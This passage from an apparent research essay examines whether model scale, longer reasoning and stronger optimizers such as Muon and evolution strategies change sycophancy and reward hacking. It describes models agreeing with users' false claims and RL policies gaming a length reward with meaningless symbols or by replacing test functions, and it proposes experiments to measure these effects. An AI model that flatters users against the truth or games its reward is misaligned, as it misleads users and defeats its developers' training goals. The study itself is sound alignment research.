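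Greater capability doesn't always bring more sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, and GPT-4 was the least affected when users suggested a wrong answer. Small models can also give in easily. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, abandoned its position under pressure on 11 of 30 questions. Switching off 20 of its neurons stopped this but also made the model worse at correcting false claims in a single exchange. Results from one model size can't show a trend, so it remains unclear whether resistance to pressure grows with size in current models.

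Comparisons between product generations can't settle this either. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) reports a "scaling paradox" in which GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-5.2 answered 92% of the questions by saying that the answer depended on further conditions, which is excessive caution rather than agreement with the user. The two models also differ in much more than size.

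Sycophancy also took fairly little training to reduce. The PaLM team briefly fine-tuned its instruction-following models on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. Before this, the models agreed with obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest rejected such sums almost every time. On opinion questions, the models matched the user's view up to 10.0% less often. This fits the view that the outcome depends on whether the training signal improves along with the model.

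### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models might also do worse when they reason for longer before answering. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. Models often found the simple answer partway through and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

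The team first asked models for more or less reasoning, then let them choose how much to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when it chose the length, but not when the team controlled it. Confusion may therefore have caused R1's long reasoning, rather than the reverse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, so the longer reasoning itself probably did some harm.

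These failures seem to differ from those of larger models. The prize tasks showed little inverse scaling with longer reasoning, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning also leaves the weights unchanged, so a decline in performance shows at most that training left the model with habits that extra thinking can make worse, not that training optimized harder.

### Whether errors become more consistent

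A model that follows the wrong objective should keep making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test for this by asking a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. Error-incoherence is the team's term for the share of total error that comes from variance.

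Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower total error on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In frontier models, errors also became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted.

This is some evidence against the idea that larger models fail mainly by pursuing the wrong goal more competently. But Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the objective, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when there is one. They worry that a flawed objective would come to dominate the error as models improve, because bias has two sources:

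$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{training}} + \text{bias}_{\text{objective}}$$

The first term is how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. Suppose that for a small model the first term is 0.3, the second is 0.2 and the variance is 0.25. Its total error is $0.5^2 + 0.25 = 0.50$, but the flawed objective alone would cause an error of only $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If a larger model has a first term of zero, the same second term and a variance of 0.01, its total error is $0.2^2 + 0.01 = 0.05$, and the flawed objective causes 80% of it.

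The objective is equally flawed for both models, so a larger share of consistent errors doesn't show that scale makes the flaw worse. Scale may only have removed other errors.

### Why closer imitation isn't a search for extremes

Inverse scaling shows that making a model larger won't fix a flawed objective and can make the flaw more visible. It is much weaker evidence for edge instantiation, because pretraining penalizes overshooting.

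Suppose that 60% of relevant passages say a broken mirror brings bad luck. A small model might give that claim a probability of 20%, a larger one 55%, and a perfect predictor 60%. As the model learns the superstition, its predictions move further from the truth until they reach 60%.

Scoring methods can make inverse scaling look more extreme than it is. Lin and colleagues had each model write its most probable next word at every step. With one true and one false answer to choose from, a model that assigns the false answer a 45% probability never writes it, while one that assigns it 55% always does. A modest improvement in fit to the training data can therefore turn a model that always answers that question truthfully into one that always answers it falsely.

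The results still matter for reinforcement learning because, as with exploits, when a larger base model defers to users more often, preference training has more sycophantic answers to reinforce, even if the training applies no more pressure.

An inverse scaling result would bear on edge instantiation only if it showed larger models overshooting. For text prediction, researchers could test this by sampling answers according to the model's own probabilities and comparing them with the training text. If 60% of passages contained a misconception, but the share of samples repeating it rose to 80% or 90% as models grew, the larger models would be doing something other than closely imitating the text.

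Training several sizes of one model against the same reward model, as proposed earlier, could also test whether larger models follow the proxy harder in sycophancy. To show that they do, larger models would have to produce more extreme flattery than smaller ones at the same KL, beyond any in the reward model's training data, while people judged their answers worse. Pan and colleagues' result, in which cars never leave the ramp, is closer to this than anything in *TruthfulQA* or the Inverse Scaling Prize.

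## Whether better optimizers change which solutions training finds

Researchers also keep improving the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, so training can get stronger without more parameters or steps. A better optimizer might reach the same solution with less compute or reach a different one.

If a better optimizer reaches the same solution as the old one in fewer steps, using it is like adding compute. A run with an optimizer that is 1.4 times as fast would be like a run 40% longer with the old one, and any reward hacking would appear sooner. If the better optimizer reaches a different solution, the resulting policy might exploit a flawed reward more, or less, than the old optimizer's policy would after a run of any length.

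### How SGD, Adam and Muon take a step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the basic rule from the first section, using a random batch of examples at each step. It changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so a weight with a slope 100 times steeper moves 100 times as far.

Adam evens this out. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and then takes the step

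$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the first step, as Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple*, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its size, so every weight moves by the same amount, $\eta$. Later, a weight whose gradients keep the same sign still moves by about $\eta$ per step, while one whose gradients keep changing sign moves much less. AdamW, the version that most language-model developers use, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

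Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The layer's gradient $G$ is then a matrix too, and one can write it as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths:

$$G = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The strengths are the entries of $\Sigma$. Muon averages recent gradients, then approximates the step $-\eta\, U V^\top$, which keeps the patterns but makes them all equally strong. The approximation takes extra computation at each step, although *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) notes that Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it doesn't store $v$.

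Suppose that a layer has just two weights, in a single row, with slopes of 10 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the first step lowers them by these amounts:

| Optimizer | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Muon | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A single row contains only one pattern, so here Muon just rescales SGD's step. With four weights in a square, it does something new. Take the gradient

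$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

SGD moves ten times as far along the first pattern as along the second. Adam's first step changes all four weights equally, so it moves only along the first pattern. Muon moves equally far along both. The three optimizers therefore differ in more than speed, because a weak pattern in the gradient can change the weights a lot under one optimizer and hardly at all under another.

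### How much compute new optimizers save

The savings in pretraining seem to be real but modest. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each one, they calculated how many training tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. For example, if Muon reached a loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW needed 14 billion, Muon's speed-up would be 1.4.

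The best optimizers, including Muon, trained the smallest models up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with AdamW and Muon scored almost the same across ten benchmarks, with averages of 67.15% and 66.98%. Wen and colleagues attribute many earlier claims of a twofold speed-up to a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

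Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that poor tuning of the larger models may also explain why the speed-up shrank. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for each model size, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished. They also show that such estimates are fragile, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

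Estimates of how much newer optimizers speed up training vary. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.55 times for Muon and 2.01 times for a modified version. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two other methods, AdEMAMix and MARS, came out well ahead on a model with 720 million parameters. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested larger models, image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at all four sizes, but each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

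For the effect of scale, whether the speed-up grows matters more than its size. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) examines whether Muon saves a constant share of compute or changes the exponent that sets how fast loss falls. Suppose that loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$ with AdamW and as $C^{-0.055}$ with a new optimizer, where $C$ is compute. AdamW then needs $C^{1.1}$ to match the new optimizer, so the speed-up is $C^{0.1}$ and doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that, in a model of about 100 million parameters, loss fell faster with more data under Muon than under SGD, but this comparison did not include AdamW. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found a speed-up that shrank as models grew.

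A constant speed-up of 1.4 times is small next to other sources of progress. If better architectures, data and optimizers together cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third every year, the speed-up would equal about four months of that progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a seventh of a tenfold increase in compute, and it is smaller than OpenAI's increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3.

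Researchers measured all of these speed-ups in pretraining, not reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss penalizes overshooting, so the speed-ups are weak evidence of how quickly a policy would reach the extremes of a reward.

### Different solutions with the same loss

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, and different optimizers can lead to different ones. If there were only one valley, every good optimizer would end at the bottom of it. The earlier argument from high dimensions suggests that most of these valleys are about equally deep, but the networks in them may still behave differently.

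In one example, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits three times in a row, shuffling the pixels differently each time and tuning each optimizer separately. Networks trained with Shampoo, a relative of Muon, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations took up fewer dimensions. The researchers describe such examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

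Vasudeva and colleagues found that the optimizer can affect whether a network relies on a shortcut. They trained small networks to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2, and added a red patch to every 0 and a green patch to every 1 and 2, so the networks could succeed by looking only at the colour. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 66.6% for networks trained with SGD and 86% for those trained with Adam.

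The coloured patch resembles a loophole, because it lets the network succeed in training without doing the intended task. But using the patch scored no higher than reading the digit, whereas the most worrying exploits score higher than doing the intended task. AdamW is also the usual optimizer for language models, presumably including most of those in the earlier experiments, so whatever protection it gives did not stop those models from hacking.

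Differences like these can come from tuning. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from random starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but their test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to about 85%. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, test accuracy varied by only four to five percentage points. Training with SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread. Well-tuned SGD, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, eliminated the spread. The researchers conclude that the whole training recipe matters here, not just the optimizer.

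Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) make a more tightly controlled comparison in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of large US stocks would fluctuate the next day. They tuned each combination of network and optimizer separately and tested it on 564,795 observations. In the strictest test, the networks in each comparison started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so only the optimizer and its settings differed.

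In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimizer. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, even though the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. Developers of those models now face the same choice. The models in these comparisons forecast stock volatility, which is very noisy, so many different forecasts can have nearly the same error. Models with equal error might agree more on a task with clearer answers.

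Researchers can compare runs at the same training loss, instead of after the same number of steps, to check whether an optimizer finds a different solution or only makes faster progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* with a family of optimizers that replace $\sqrt{v}$ in Adam's formula with $v^p$, where $p = 0$ gives roughly SGD with momentum and $p = 1/2$ gives roughly Adam. At equal loss, most of the differences between learning rates disappeared, but the differences between values of $p$ remained. The learning rate therefore mainly affected how far training had progressed, while the type of optimizer also affected how training distributed its updates among the weights.

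A language model with a lower pretraining loss doesn't always perform better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters. Past that point, a developer who counted Muon's speed-up as extra compute would overestimate how good the finished model is.

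Pascanu and colleagues also describe an argument that larger models should need to move less from their initial parameters to fit their objective. The reasoning is that larger networks have many more minima, so a small-step search is more likely to find one close to where it began. This depends on the search being local, so it would not apply to an optimizer that took very large steps.

### Rules that some optimizers learn and others miss

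Optimizers have no fixed order from weak to strong. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with a single hidden layer on artificial data with a known rule. In one task, the label was the product of several hidden signs, each +1 or −1. The network had to combine all of them, because any smaller set gave no information about the label.

All three optimizers learned the rule well with up to eight signs. With more signs, their test accuracy separated:

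| Number of signs | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

The oldest of the three methods did best. With 13 or more signs, all three had close to the 50% accuracy of guessing, though an ideal predictor could still have been right more than 90% of the time.

Muon did best on a different task, which had three kinds of example, each with its own rule. Muon reached 67.6% accuracy on the rarest kind, which made up 10% of the data, compared with 55.6% for SGD with momentum and 56.0% for Adam. Across all examples, however, Muon led SGD by only about one point.

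Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs, so the networks could no longer use them to fit noise. Accuracy on the rare examples rose to between 84% and 89% with all three optimizers, and Muon's lead over SGD disappeared. Muon's advantage therefore depended on the network being able to fit that noise, and it might not carry over to a different task.

The result on rare examples suggests one way the optimizer could affect reward hacking. An exploit that appears in few rollouts contributes little to the average gradient, so it may be a weak pattern there. Because Muon strengthens weak patterns, it might make a rare exploit common sooner than SGD would. But it would also strengthen noise and rare honest solutions, so the net effect could be more reward hacking or less.

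### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

None of these comparisons of SGD, Adam and Muon involved a reward that a policy could hack. More direct evidence comes from Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, who replaced gradient-based reinforcement learning altogether. Their method adds random noise to all of a model's weights to make 30 altered copies, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the copies that did well:

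$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. $Z_n$ measures how far the copy's reward was above or below average, in standard deviations. The method resembles the random search in *Neural Thickets* but repeats the search from a new starting point each round.

The claim that this method leads to less reward hacking rests on one task. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers and rewarded it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full reward.

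With GRPO and a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, the model sometimes gave short strings of meaningless symbols. With penalties of about 0.017 and 0.046 it did not. The evolution strategies used no penalty and never produced this hack, although they earned about as much reward or more. The policy also stayed closer to its starting point, with an average KL of 0.27 or 0.81 depending on the settings, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO. (The GRPO figures leave out the runs that hacked.)

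The main comparison had only four runs per setting, or eight with evolution strategies. If GRPO hacks in a quarter of its runs and evolution strategies are equally prone to hacking, there is still about a 10% chance that none of the eight evolution strategies runs would hack. The hack also earned no more reward than the honest answer, so the experiment can't show what evolution strategies would do when an exploit scores higher.

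Qiu, Gan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO picks each word partly at random, so it can by chance pick a meaningless symbol that scores well, whereas the altered copies of the model used in evolution strategies always choose the most likely next word. Second, evolution strategies reward a setting of the weights only if nearby settings also do well. Suppose an exploit scores 1 but only 10% of altered copies still manage it, while an honest solution scores 0.8 and works in 95% of copies. If failed copies score nothing, the averages are 0.1 and 0.76, so the method favours the honest solution.

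This protection works only against fragile exploits. A simple exploit, such as replacing the test function, could easily survive a little noise in the weights. Evolution strategies would then favour it as much as any other robust solution that scores well.

On arithmetic puzzles with an exact checker, the method brought the same 7B model to 66.8% accuracy, while the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms reached 55.1% with the same number of evaluations. So the method was not weaker in general, and a method can be more efficient at raising reward without being more prone to hacking. But this one differs from GRPO in how it explores, generates answers and updates the weights, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

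### Comparing optimizers on a task with a loophole

A direct test would train copies of one language model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and change only the optimizer, using SGD, AdamW and Muon. *Countdown-Code* would be a convenient setting because its loophole is already well understood. Evolution strategies could be a fourth method, since they did well on the same kind of puzzle. Few models learned to exploit the loophole from reinforcement learning alone, so the runs should start from a model fine-tuned on data that includes a small share of hacked solutions. Researchers would have to tune each method separately, because a poor learning rate could make an optimizer look safer than it is.

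Researchers should then compare the optimizers' policies at the same proxy reward. If the policies hack equally often at each level of reward, a better optimizer only reaches that level sooner, and its speed-up counts as extra compute. If Muon's policies hack in 40% of rollouts when they pass 80% of the tests, while AdamW's hack in 20% at the same pass rate, the optimizer has changed which solution training finds. Repeating the test with exploits that vary in how often the policy uses them before training would show whether Muon favours rare ones.

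The test would need many runs. An optimizer that is 1.4 times as fast should make hacking start about 29% earlier. In *SimHack*, groups of five identical runs differed by almost that much on average, so with five runs per optimizer, it would be hard to distinguish a real speed-up from chance. With 20 runs each, the chance difference would be about half as large.
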